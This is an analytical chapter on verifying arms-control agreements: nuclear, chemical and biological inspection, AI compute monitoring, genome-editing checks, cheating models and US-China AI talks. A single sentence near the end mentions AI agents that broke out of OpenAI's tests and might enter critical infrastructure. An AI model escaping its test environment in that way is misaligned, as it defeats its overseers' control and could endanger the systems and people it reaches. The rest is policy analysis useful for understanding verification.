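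Inspectors can suddenly lose even good access. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran restricted inspections, and in the following months the International Atomic Energy Agency could not verify the whereabouts of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. That is more than ten "significant quantities", each being roughly the amount from which the agency cannot rule out that a bomb could be made.

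### Chemical plants and stockpiles

The Chemical Weapons Convention applies the same four steps to an industry with thousands of sites. Its parties declare plants that make or use scheduled chemicals above set amounts, and large plants that make other organic chemicals. OPCW inspectors give 48 hours' notice before visiting Schedule 2 plants and five days' notice for most others. They tour the plant, read its records and sometimes take samples.

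Companies worry that inspections will expose their trade secrets, so inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention can run their analysis equipment in a restricted mode. The software compares a sample with a library of chemicals relevant to the convention and reports only the matches. Designers of AI verification now want very similar limits on what inspections of models and code reveal.

Before the pandemic, the OPCW made about 240 industry inspections a year, and nearly 5,000 sites were open to inspection. At that rate, inspectors would visit an average site about once every 20 years. They visit the most sensitive plants much more often, but most of the others have only a small chance of a visit in any given year. This may be enough to deter a company from neglecting the rules, but a government that planned to make a nerve agent would probably use a site it had not declared.

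Destruction has been easier to verify than a promise not to make weapons, because inspectors can watch it happen. Eight states declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, and OPCW inspectors stayed at the destruction plants while they operated, counting munitions and monitoring the instruments. The United States destroyed the last of the declared stocks in July 2023. However, the total includes only what states declared. Syria declared 1,300 tonnes in 2013, and OPCW experts spent the next decade questioning gaps in that declaration. After the Assad government fell in December 2024, the OPCW said that more than 100 further sites might have been involved in Syria's chemical weapons programme.

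The convention allows challenge inspections of undeclared sites. Any party may ask the OPCW to inspect any place in another party's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. That state may get as little as 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive. It may cover equipment unrelated to the complaint, and negotiations over how far inside the team may go can take several days. The Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of its members vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous or abusive.

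No state has requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force in 1997, although the United States has publicly accused several parties of breaking it. A request is a formal accusation, and a government that makes one may have to reveal secret intelligence. If inspectors then find nothing, perhaps because the accused state used the days of negotiation over access to remove evidence, that state can claim that the OPCW has cleared it. The accused state can also request an inspection in return. States have also had less confrontational options. After the Salisbury poisoning, Britain asked the OPCW for technical help in identifying the poison, and in Syria the organisation sent fact-finding missions to investigate reported attacks.

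The threat of a challenge inspection may still have deterred some cheating, though nobody can measure how much. But after almost 30 years without a request, the first one would cause a diplomatic crisis whatever the inspectors found. If an AI treaty relied on parties to accuse each other and request inspections, those inspections might go unused too.

### Biology without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectorate because its negotiators gave up verification to reach agreement. The Soviet Union refused inspections on its territory. The United States was willing to sign a ban it could not check because it had already given up its own biological weapons in 1969, believing that they added little to its nuclear arsenal. A British draft of 1969 would have provided for investigations of alleged use, but negotiators dropped them from the final text. A party that suspects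 a breach can consult the accused state or complain to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. Russia made the first such complaint in 2022, about American-funded laboratories in Ukraine, and the council rejected its call for an inquiry.

Accounting of the nuclear kind would also be of little use, because a laboratory can regrow a stock of microbes from one vial.

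The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its weapons programme. From the early 1970s it hid much of the work in Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian network of drug and vaccine institutes. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed tainted meat, and Western intelligence agencies suspected the truth but could not prove it. The strongest evidence came from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, who defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

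British and American experts visited some of the institutes in 1991, after Pasechnik had told them what to look for. They saw equipment that was hard to explain as civilian, such as a chamber for testing explosions, but their hosts claimed an innocent use for each item. Even with a defector's help, the experts left with stronger suspicions but no proof.

From 1995, the convention's parties negotiated a protocol to add checks. The 2001 draft, about 200 pages long, would have created a small organisation and required states to declare their biodefence programmes, high-containment laboratories and vaccine plants. Inspectors would have visited randomly chosen declared sites and investigated suspicious outbreaks or facilities. In July 2001, the United States rejected the text and said that redrafting could not fix it. American officials argued that the checks would not catch a determined cheat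 but would expose biodefence work and drug companies' secrets.

The first half of the American argument was probably right. A state can move a small weapons laboratory or disguise it as vaccine research, and visits to declared sites would rarely find it. Supporters replied that the protocol would make concealment harder and give inspectors a legal way to ask questions. A programme the size of Biopreparat would have had to declare or hide dozens of large institutes. The protocol's collapse left the convention with voluntary reporting. Since 1987 its parties have promised to report each year on their high-containment laboratories and unusual outbreaks, but only about half do.

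Verification returned to the agenda in December 2022, when the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention created a working group on strengthening it. In December 2024 the group nearly agreed to create two modest bodies, one to advise on science and one to support technical cooperation, but it decides by consensus and did not reach one. President Trump told the UN in September 2025 that his government would develop an AI system to verify the convention, but he did not explain what the system would observe. As of late 2026, the convention still has no inspectorate. The working group missed its goal of finishing by the end of 2025, and its final deadline is the next review conference, due no later than 2027.

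### AI chips and data centres

Verification of limits on AI exists only as designs and experiments. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper that has not been through peer review, divide the problem into four questions:

- Did the chips in declared data centres do the work their owner reported?
- Did that work comply with the rules?
- Did those chips also do work that the owner left out?
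- Are there data centres, or scattered collections of chips, that nobody has declared?

A state that wants to cheat will do so where inspectors are least likely to notice, so the system is about as strong as its weakest answer to these four questions. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of checks, each of which could in principle answer all four.

| Layer | What it observes | Readiness | What it can miss |
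|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Code, models and data on the chip | Some features exist but are probably hackable | Work on chips whose security somebody has broken |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Designs only; the strongest need new hardware | Encrypted traffic |
| Analogue sensors | Power use, heat and electromagnetic signals | Laboratory research | Violations smaller than the margin of error |
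| Whistleblower programmes | What staff choose to report | Could start soon | Projects with few, loyal staff |
| Interviews | Contradictions and slips | Could start soon | People who lie well |
| National intelligence | Intercepted messages, spies' reports and hacked files | In use already | Well-guarded projects |

Checks built into the chip would reveal the most. Secure boot stops a chip from starting unless it has approved system software, which could keep a signed record of every job. But security researchers have repeatedly broken such features. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and a competitor's protective technologies. Designers often cannot repair a hardware flaw once the chip is made, and replacing 4 million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

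Separate devices avoid some of these problems because both sides could examine them and add them to existing chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a gateway that would record the traffic in and out of a cluster for later checking. The design is still schematic and does not address undeclared chips. Another method is to rerun randomly chosen parts of a declared training run on a computer both sides trust and check whether the results match. Power meters would then show whether the declared work accounts for all the electricity the chips used.

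Some experimental evidence now supports using power meters to detect hidden training. During training, thousands of chips usually calculate, exchange results and start again together, so their power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) shows that a meter outside the chips can detect this rhythm when somebody hides training inside declared inference (running finished models for users). The researchers also tested ways to disguise the training. With the best disguise, about one run in seven was still undetected after a day, but training an equally good model took 93 per cent more computing power. A real run lasts weeks or months, which would probably give the detector more chances to identify it.

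This result is promising for data centres that have meters, but a rich state might pay twice as much for a decisive lead. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, assume that states may spend billions of dollars on cheating, and want checks that raise the cost of a violation at least a hundredfold. Having to disguise a violation from a meter nearly doubles its cost, which is far less than that, so meters would have to be combined with other checks.

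Checks that rely on people need little new technology, and large AI projects involve many people. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 for its first Gemini models. But the Soviet Union's Biopreparat operated for about 16 years before a senior scientist defected, even though it and its partners employed far more people than these AI projects. Baker and colleagues also expect AI systems to take over more of the engineering, which would leave fewer people who could report violations.

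The survey by Scher and Thiergart, who worked at MIRI, focuses more on what governments could do early. They judged that states could set up a chip register, count chips in declared data centres and install cameras within about a year, given the political will. Chips that report their own location would take two to four years. A tamper-proof box containing a chip and a second processor to supervise it would take one or two years to develop and about another year to produce and fit. They thought most other mechanisms would need years of research.

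One of the more practical proposals is to divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. Text answers could still reach users, but the groups could not exchange data quickly enough to train a large model together. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code. However, the slow connections might also block services that send images or video, and new training methods might need less communication, which would make the limits less effective.

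Hidden data centres are the hardest problem. Scher and Thiergart think that satellites and intelligence might find sites with more than 50,000 AI chips, but that smaller ones would be too easy to disguise among the tens of thousands of ordinary data centres. They would therefore track chips from the factory, which is feasible for new chips because fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced ones. But millions of older chips are already in use, and nobody has a complete record of where they are.

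These methods may miss violations of the strictest proposed treaties. Baker and colleagues designed their layers to catch the use of thousands of chips for several months. By the earlier estimates for the H100, 2,000 of these chips would perform about 8 × 10²⁴ operations in three months. MIRI's draft treaty bans training above 10²⁴ operations, so a training run several times over the limit might still be too small to detect reliably. The treaty's restrictions on research are even harder to check, because ideas, unlike chips, have no physical presence to inspect. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 mechanisms that might help, including ways to find secret projects and to monitor laboratories that do high-risk work.

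### Does AI have a physical signature?

The main objection to verifying compliance with AI agreements is that software emits nothing inspectors can measure, as they can measure uranium's radiation. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, cite the 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads, and any trained expert could repeat the measurement. Fujimoto and Benz argue that no comparable test can show in advance whether an AI system will cause harm, and that research into the inner workings of models is not mature enough to provide one.

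Chips and data centres can be detected physically. A large cluster draws a great deal of power and gives off heat, and inspectors can count its chips. Uranium accounting works in the same way, since inspectors measure material rather than judge a government's intentions.

How compliance can be checked depends on the rule. Physical measurements can support a limit on training compute, at least while training needs large clusters, but they cannot show whether a model has a forbidden capability. To check that, inspectors would have to test the model itself, despite the problems with capability tests, and confirm that it was the same model the developer used. Inspectors also could not detect that a finished model had been copied to another country by looking for missing material, because the original stays in place.

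Inspectors would also have to protect what they saw, since a model and its code are worth stealing. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes the ideal scheme as one that proves compliance while keeping both sides' most important secrets safe. The chemical inspectors' restricted software does this for a plant's products. For AI, a protected computer could run an agreed test and release only a pass or fail. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried a version of this with Anthropic. But a company that volunteers for a trial is not trying to cheat, so the trial shows little about how well the method would work against a hostile state.

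### How long a verified pause could last

Even a good inspection system may become inadequate as the technology advances. Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, uses a mathematical model in *Agreements Have a Clock* to estimate how soon that could happen. The model has two countries, one six months ahead of the other, that both pause work on more capable AI. The follower gets about 81 per cent of its initial progress from ideas that spread from the leader, so it would need 12 months, not six, to catch up if the leader stopped.

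In the model, neither country's AI improves during the pause, but both keep adding chips, and their total computing power doubles every six months. A follower that starts cheating later in the pause therefore takes less time to catch up. The other side has that much time to discover the breach and restart its own programme.

The central result is that both countries can have reason to comply only if the monitoring needed to deter cheating reduces neither country's payoff by more than that country gains from the pause. In the worked example, a country's payoff is 2.5 if both comply, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it cheats without being caught in time. If the other country catches it in time, the race resumes and the cheater gets 1.0.

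Compared with a race, then, complying is worth 1.5 for certain, while cheating is worth 2.2 or nothing. Cheating does not pay if the chance of getting away with it is at most 1.5 / 2.2, or about 68 per cent. Let *m* be the average number of times a month that monitoring would expose a secret programme, and *w* the window in months. The chance that a cheat escapes is e^(−*mw*), so deterrence requires:

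*mw* ≥ ln(2.2 / 1.5) ≈ 0.383

Monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27*m*, and no country will accept a reduction larger than the 1.5 it gains from the agreement, so *m* can be at most 1.5 / 27, or about 0.056. The shortest window that still allows an agreement is therefore 0.383 / 0.056, or about 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time is 12 months when the pause begins, 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two years. It falls below 6.9 months at month 18.9, and from then on the monitoring needed would reduce each country's payoff by more than the agreement adds.

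How long the pause could last depends heavily on the inputs. If monitoring cost half as much, the pause could last until month 31.8, but if it cost twice as much, no agreement would be possible. If computing power doubled every three months, the pause could last only until month 10.9. More evenly matched rivals have less time, and a follower with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months. Such rivals could not start an agreement unless monitoring became cheaper. If both countries also committed to the same verified safety research, the pause would become more valuable and could last until month 25.5.

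Gan chose illustrative values for the payoffs and the cost of monitoring rather than estimating them from data, so the 18.9 months are not a forecast. The conclusion that the pause runs out is more robust, because it depends only on the time to catch up shrinking while the benefits and costs of the agreement stay the same. A treaty could address this by stopping the parties from adding chips, which in the model would keep the window at 12 months and prevent the pause from running out.

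Deterrence in the model is also limited, because a state that cheats anyway at the minimum level of monitoring still succeeds 68 per cent of the time. This might be tolerable if the stake were a commercial lead, but hardly if one secret success could be catastrophic. To reduce the success rate to 5 per cent at the start of the pause, *m* would have to be ln(20) / 12, or 0.25, which is four and a half times the level the countries in the example would pay for.

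### Edited embryos

The treaties and drafts on heritable genome editing have no system of inspection. Under the Oviedo Convention, the Council of Europe's secretary general can ask a party to explain how its law implements the convention, but nobody visits clinics. An inspector's main evidence would be the clinic's records and the family's DNA.

Clinic records are the only source that could reveal an edit before a pregnancy starts. A well-run clinic records every embryo it creates, tests, freezes or transfers, and an editing project also needs guide molecules, editing proteins and unusual genetic tests. Britain already licenses and inspects its clinics and keeps a national register of treatments. Inspectors elsewhere could use similar records, but a lawbreaking clinic can falsify them. A Chinese court found that He Jiankui's team had forged its ethics approval and sent other people to take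 blood tests in place of the HIV-positive fathers. The twins had already been born when a journalist found documents about the project in a public trial registry and exposed it in November 2018.

Sequencing can be more objective but usually comes later. A laboratory compares the child's DNA with that of both parents and looks for letters that neither parent has. Every child has some new single-letter changes, on average about 70 among the 6 billion letters inherited, so one extra change does not by itself prove that the child's DNA was edited. An inspector would look for changes where editors have a reason to make them, such as in the cholesterol gene PCSK9.

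Suppose an agency listed 1,000 such places. Each child has two copies of each place, which makes 2,000 letters to check. The chance of a natural new change at any of them is about:

2,000 × 70 / 6,000,000,000 ≈ 1 in 43,000

Fertility clinics help produce at least half a million babies a year. If the agency tested all of them, about 12 would have a suspicious change by chance, probably many more than the edited children. Further tests could clear most of these families. An edited child might have the same new change in both copies of a gene, which almost never happens naturally, or unintended changes in DNA that resembles the target. More accurate editing will make these traces rarer.

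Some edits would be hard to detect. If a father has one healthy and one harmful copy of a gene, and a clinic repairs the harmful copy in an embryo, the child seems to have inherited the healthy one. Only a close study of the surrounding DNA would reveal the repair. Mosaicism, in which only some of the child's cells carry the edit, can also hide it, because the blood sample may come from cells without it. Comparing the child's DNA with the parents' requires both genetic parents, so an anonymous sperm or egg donor would make the comparison less reliable. He Jiankui's edits would have been easier to find, because Cas9 left deletions that neither parent had.

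A laboratory could test the fetus's DNA in the mother's blood from about the tenth week of pregnancy. By then, a clinic that had edited the embryo would have broken the ban, and the authorities would have no acceptable way to reverse the edit. Nuclear inspectors try to warn other countries before a state has a bomb, while genetic testing would mainly help to find the people responsible and arrange medical care for the child.

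Testing every child conceived through a fertility clinic would be a serious intrusion on privacy. It would mean sequencing about 1.5 million people a year, nearly all of them uninvolved in any violation. The results would reveal risks of disease and sometimes that a man is not the father of his child, and a leak could stigmatize an edited child for life. Britain plans to offer genome sequencing to all newborns within about ten years, so some of the data may exist anyway. But parents would be consenting to sequencing for their baby's health care, and some would refuse if the police or an international agency could search the results. It would make more sense to inspect clinics routinely, protect staff who report abuses, and sequence families only when there is specific evidence against a clinic. This system would miss some violations, but a missed edit would do much less harm than a missed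 bomb.

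## Why rival states rarely accept limits

### When cheating pays

A government that accepts a limit is betting that its rivals will keep to it too, and that depends largely on whether cheating would pay them. Suppose a state that secretly breaks an agreement gains *b* each month. Inspectors or spies have a chance *p* of catching it in any month, and it then loses *L* through sanctions, a renewed race or an attack. They need 1/*p* months on average to catch it, so it can expect to gain about *b*/*p* first. The agreement deters cheating only while:

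*b* / *p* < *L*

In a simple example, a state that cheats on a treaty gains 1 unit a month (*b* = 1) and loses 10 when it is caught (*L* = 10). If the monthly chance of detection (*p*) is 0.2, the cheating lasts about five months and gains 5, which is less than the 10 the state then loses. If *p* is 0.05, the cheating lasts about 20 months and gains 20, so the state comes out ahead. It breaks even at *p* = 0.1. Heavier penalties can make up for poor detection, but only if other governments are willing to impose them.

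The formula assumes that a cheating state gains steadily and is still punished at the end. Many secret weapons programmes instead yield nothing until they finish, and the finished weapon may then protect its owner from punishment. If such a project takes 12 months, its chance of finishing undetected is 7 per cent at *p* = 0.2, and the prize would have to be worth about 135 to justify the risk of losing 10. At *p* = 0.05 the chance is 54 per cent, and a prize worth 9 is enough. Gan's model of an AI pause is a more elaborate version of this all-or-nothing case. Anyone who expects superintelligence to give its owner a decisive lead believes the prize is enormous, so even fairly good monitoring may not deter them.

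### What inspectors learn

Rival states seldom let inspectors go everywhere, even though full access would make violations easier to detect. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains that inspectors who check a base for banned missiles also learn what else is there, how well defended it is and where to aim. Monitoring thorough enough to reassure one side may therefore make the other easier to attack.

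Their model has one state that could arm and another that watches it. An attempt to arm costs *k* and succeeds with probability λ, in which case everyone soon knows. If the attempt fails, the watching state detects it with probability τ. Let *G* be what the new weapon is worth to the arming state, compared with its position under punishment. Let *S* be what the two sides together save by avoiding a race or a war, which is the most the watching state can offer as a reward for restraint. Leaving out the model's discount for delay, an agreement can deter arming if:

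[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*

The left side is the reward a cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. For illustration, let *S* = 20, *G* = 100 and *k* = 1. If an attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success, the watching state must detect at least 16 per cent of failed attempts. If a more skilled arming state has a 10 per cent chance, the figure rises to 39 per cent.

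An agreement requires a minimum level of monitoring, but there is also a maximum, above which the watching state learns so much that it would gain more by attacking or building up its own forces than by keeping the agreement. An agreement is possible only if the minimum is below the maximum. In the model, an agreement would always be possible without this security risk, however strong the temptation to cheat, because perfect monitoring would leave neither side militarily worse off than having no agreement, and both would save the cost of the race.

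Coe and Vaynman tested the argument on three periods. The years between the world wars give the clearest evidence, because the same governments reached different results for different weapons. The naval treaties of Washington (1922) and London (1930) limited large warships without inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident that it would hear of one. Limits on air and land forces would have been easier to evade, because a factory could switch from airliners to bombers and conscripts could be sent home and recalled. France insisted on inspections. Britain refused them, partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks of war material had run, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". France might then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. American officials feared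 that inspections would show the Japanese too much about the defences of the Philippines. The governments reached no agreement on air or land forces.

In Iraq after 1991, inspectors asked to see Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of the Special Security Organisation. These were plausible places to hide weapons work, but the same organisation guarded Saddam's life, and the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, and in captured recordings Saddam and his officials discussed the danger that inspections posed to the regime. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, yet it kept obstructing visits to these sites, and American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt. Coe and Vaynman conclude that if inspections had not carried this risk, Iraq would have accepted them in full and the 2003 war would not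 have happened. It is plausible that Iraq would have accepted, but the claim about the war is harder to accept because it assumes Washington would have left Saddam in power once it was satisfied about his weapons.

During the Cold War, most agreements covered arms that each side could count on its own. A proposed missile freeze failed in 1964, but the SALT I talks succeeded a few years later, once satellites could monitor the silos. Intermediate-range missiles were small and mobile, so the 1987 treaty needed inspectors. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", but then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own most secret plants. The final terms gave inspectors access to one production facility, where a sensor identified banned missiles as they left without recording details of other missiles.

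The arms races in these three periods account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that figure doesn't show how much of the arms racing the trade-off caused.

Other scholars think the obstacle arises before negotiations begin. According to Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, the two sides must first be open to some bargain, and at present they do not seem to be. Trachtenberg (2025) argues in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* that meaningful agreements are impossible because Russia and China want to overturn the order that American negotiators hope to stabilise. This seems too strong, since the Soviet Union also wanted to overturn that order but signed several agreements that held for years.

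*Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, by Lamberth and Scharre, stresses that a weapon's military usefulness affects whether states will accept limits on it. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible than chemical ones, but states have given up only chemical weapons, because they were less useful in war. That also helps explain why more than 190 states accept chemical weapons inspections. A government that doesn't want a weapon has less to lose by proving it has none. Coe and Vaynman's argument matters most for weapons between these extremes, where both sides want a limit but cannot agree on one.

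If rival states get as far as negotiating limits on advanced AI, they are likely to find that inspections reveal too much. An inspector in a data centre might learn how a rival's best model works, what its army uses the model for, and where to cut the power. Under MIRI's draft treaty, which lets parties bomb violators as a last resort, the chip register would also serve as a list of targets. Restricted software and tamper-proof boxes are attempts to make compliance easier to verify without revealing anything else.

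### Telling military from civilian use

Jane Vaynman and the political scientist Tristan Volpe asked in 2023 which technologies make this trade-off severe. Nearly every technology has some civilian use, so knowing that one is "dual-use" does not help much in judging whether states can limit it. Vaynman and Volpe therefore separated two properties.

The first property is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. That depends on what the equipment looks like, whether the military and civilian versions come from the same production process, where their owners deploy them, and how quickly one can be converted into the other. If the two are hard to tell apart, monitoring has to be closer. The second property is how widely armies and the civilian economy use the technology, which depends on its range of uses and its cost. When a technology is widely used, an inspector who comes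 to check one item also sees many military and commercial secrets.

Vaynman and Volpe applied this to 24 technologies, some of which changed over time, giving 29 cases.

| Military and civilian versions | Extent of use | Cases | Examples | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Narrow | 2 | Long-range missiles since 1970, early satellites | Agreements with few obstacles |
| Hard to tell apart | Narrow | 6 | Nuclear technology, chemical weapons | Agreements possible with close inspection |
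| Easy to tell apart | Wide | 16 | Warships, aircraft, armoured vehicles | Agreements that rely on spying or restrict inspectors |
| Hard to tell apart | Wide | 5 | Drones, cyber weapons, satellites since 1970 | Almost no agreements |

Over time, space rockets became easier to distinguish from weapons, while satellites became harder to distinguish. In the early 1960s, the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for its space programme and its missiles, so the United States wanted inspectors at both. By the early 1970s, the missiles were in underground silos and the space rockets had grown larger. Analysts could tell them apart, and the United States stopped asking for inspections. With satellites, a spacecraft that can dock with one to repair it can also disable it. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989, and Soviet negotiators repeatedly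 asked to include the American space shuttle among the banned weapons.

Nuclear fuel production fits the scheme well. The same centrifuges can serve a power station or a bomb, so inspection must be close, but inspecting an enrichment plant reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967, West German officials feared industrial espionage by inspectors, but still saw an advantage in showing Moscow that they were not building a bomb. Warheads fit less well because work on a bomb's explosive parts is small in scale, resembles ordinary weapons testing and may take place on any military base.

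Vaynman and Volpe expect attempts to limit military AI to fail because they expect AI to be widely used and its military and civilian uses to be hard to tell apart. They suggest rules on behaviour instead, because other states can observe behaviour through its effects, though only after the damage is done. Their prediction goes beyond their evidence, because they left out technologies that merely improve other weapons, such as microprocessors and communications, and much military AI is of that kind.

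A cap on training would also avoid the first problem, since it would apply to every large run, military or civilian. The second problem would remain, because the sites that train frontier models also run finished models for banks, hospitals and armies, whose secrets an inspector might see. Still, frontier training takes place at relatively few sites, while AI as a whole is spreading through the economy, so a rule on training might be closer to the nuclear case than a rule on "AI" would be.

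Human enhancement technologies fall into more than one row of the scheme. Pilots and students take the same stimulant pills, which are widely used. Powered frames for carrying loads are easier to recognise. Heritable editing is a narrow technique confined to fertility clinics, and a rule against starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo applies whether an army or a couple requested it. The scheme was designed for weapons, so it is only a rough guide here, but it suggests that a general ban on enhancement would combine several verification problems that negotiators could otherwise handle separately.

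### The Baruch Plan

The first attempt to put a dual-use technology under international control failed within three years. On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier appointed by President Truman, presented the American plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. It drew on a report by a group that included Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the bomb. The group thought that inspecting each country's nuclear plants would not be enough, because governments would compete to get as close to a weapon as the rules allowed. The group wanted an international authority to run the dangerous work itself.

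Baruch's plan had four main terms:

- An International Atomic Development Authority would own or manage all atomic activities that could threaten world security, from uranium mines onwards.
- It would license and inspect the remaining activities, and promote peaceful uses.
- Violators would face swift punishment, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to prevent it.
- The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only after the system of control was working.

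The plan raised both *p* and *L* in the cheating condition. Only the authority could run an enrichment plant, so any national plant would be a violation, and nobody would have to work out its purpose. Baruch himself had added the clause removing the veto, which was supposed to make the penalty certain. Dean Acheson, the senior American diplomat who had overseen the earlier report, thought Moscow could only see the clause as an attempt to turn the UN into an alliance behind an American threat of war.

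Five days later, Andrei Gromyko answered for the Soviet Union by proposing a convention that would forbid making or using atomic weapons and require states to destroy their stocks within three months of it taking effect. Each state would punish violations under its own law, committees would work out methods of control afterwards, and the veto would stay. A year later the Soviet government accepted periodic inspections of declared plants, though it still refused international ownership.

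Each government wanted the other to take the first risk. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its mines and laboratories while the United States still had the only atomic bombs, about nine of them in mid-1946. Gromyko's would have required the United States to destroy those bombs before anyone could check what Soviet scientists were doing. The commission approved a report based on the American plan on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan then stalled in the Security Council, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

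Historians still disagree about why the Baruch Plan failed. Some think Stalin would have rejected any terms because he wanted a bomb. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet project, stresses that Stalin thought Hiroshima had upset the balance of power and was determined to restore it. Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the plan. Others blame the American terms, especially the veto clause and the long transition, as well as Baruch's unwillingness to bargain. The bomb tests that the United States began in the Pacific on 1 July, two and a half weeks after the plan was presented, did not help the negotiations.

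Coe and Vaynman's trade-off suggests a third explanation. Secrecy was one of the few protections the Soviet Union had against American bombers, and foreign managers at its mines and plants would have ended that secrecy. American officials also worried about their own secrets. A 1951 CIA report on disarmament noted that freer inspection would let the Soviet Union hide less but would reveal more about the United States.

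These explanations can all be partly right. The date of Stalin's order makes it doubtful that milder terms from Baruch would have succeeded, but only a serious offer of such terms could have tested that, and neither side made one. The dispute over the veto is likely to return if states ever negotiate on AI. MIRI's two drafts already differ on the veto. The later one lets the United States and China each block a decision, so it would be hard to enforce against either.

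### Enhanced soldiers

States compete in the same way to enhance their soldiers. Armies have long given stimulants to tired troops, and several governments now have policies on which other enhancements they would use.

In December 2020, France's armed forces ministry published an opinion from its ethics committee on the "augmented soldier". The committee accepted research on enhancement, including drugs and implants, but ruled out genetic enhancement and any change that would undermine a soldier's free will or prevent a return to civilian life. Florence Parly, the minister at the time, said France would prefer equipment that soldiers wear to changes inside the body. She added that France had to prepare for the possibility that other countries might not share its scruples.

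American policy is more permissive about drugs. The US Air Force has allowed pilots on long missions to take dextroamphetamine or modafinil to stay awake, in principle with their consent. Federal law also lets the president waive a service member's consent to an unapproved drug in a particular operation, if he finds that seeking consent would harm national security. In 2018 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began a programme on non-surgical brain interfaces for healthy personnel.

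British and German defence planners suggested in a 2021 study that national interest might ultimately decide whether states use human enhancement, whatever the ethical arguments. The study was not official policy in either country, but it described the logic of an arms race more plainly than governments usually do. Rumours can also drive such a race. In December 2020 John Ratcliffe, then the US director of national intelligence, wrote that China had tested biological enhancement on its soldiers. He published no evidence, and China's foreign ministry called the article lies. Such accusations are hard to settle because proof would have to come from soldiers' medical records, which would also show how fit an army was to fight.

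Cheating on a treaty against military drugs would be very hard to detect. Many drugs leave the body within days, and no army is likely to let a rival test its pilots' blood before a mission. The gain from cheating is also small, since keeping pilots awake rarely decides a war. This makes a limit less urgent and perhaps less tempting to break.

Heritable editing is unlikely to start an arms race, despite Harari's fear of engineered armies. A state that edited embryos today would wait about 18 years for its first recruits, without knowing whether the edits had worked, and its rivals would have most of that time to notice and respond. A government might still want a more intelligent population over several generations, but it would have to value that distant and uncertain benefit very highly to cheat on a ban. The pressure to cheat would be much weaker than for AI, where a lead of months may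 matter.

### Washington and Beijing in 2026

A limit on advanced AI depends most on the consent of the United States and China. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits.

According to *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, an AFP report in The Straits Times, the two governments described these results in nearly the same way. China's foreign ministry called the talks the "China-US AI Dialogue", while the White House used "super intelligence" and claimed that the leaders had agreed on that term, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) also reported. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) gives the American name as the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The difference may be harmless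 in a meeting's title, but it would matter a good deal in a treaty, because a rule on superintelligence in the usual sense would cover no existing system, while a rule on AI in general would cover even simple software such as spam filters.

AFP also quoted Stephen Wu, an investment fund manager, who asked what would count as an incident and who would answer at each end. A stolen model, an intrusion by an AI agent and a market crash would require different officials. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, gave the best reason for a channel. If agents like those that broke out of OpenAI's tests got into Chinese or American infrastructure, neither government would have an obvious way to convince the other that it had not ordered an attack.

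A channel like this is much easier to accept than a limit, since neither side gains anything by secretly breaking it. It can still fail when someone needs it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day, in a television interview, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent gave the fullest account of what they said about military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him as saying that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that it should not be autonomous "for major military actions".

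The first of these two rules would cover a drone that picks its own target, but the second might not, depending on what counts as "major". An officer who approves a machine's recommendation within seconds is "involved" in the decision but may not be "in charge" of it.

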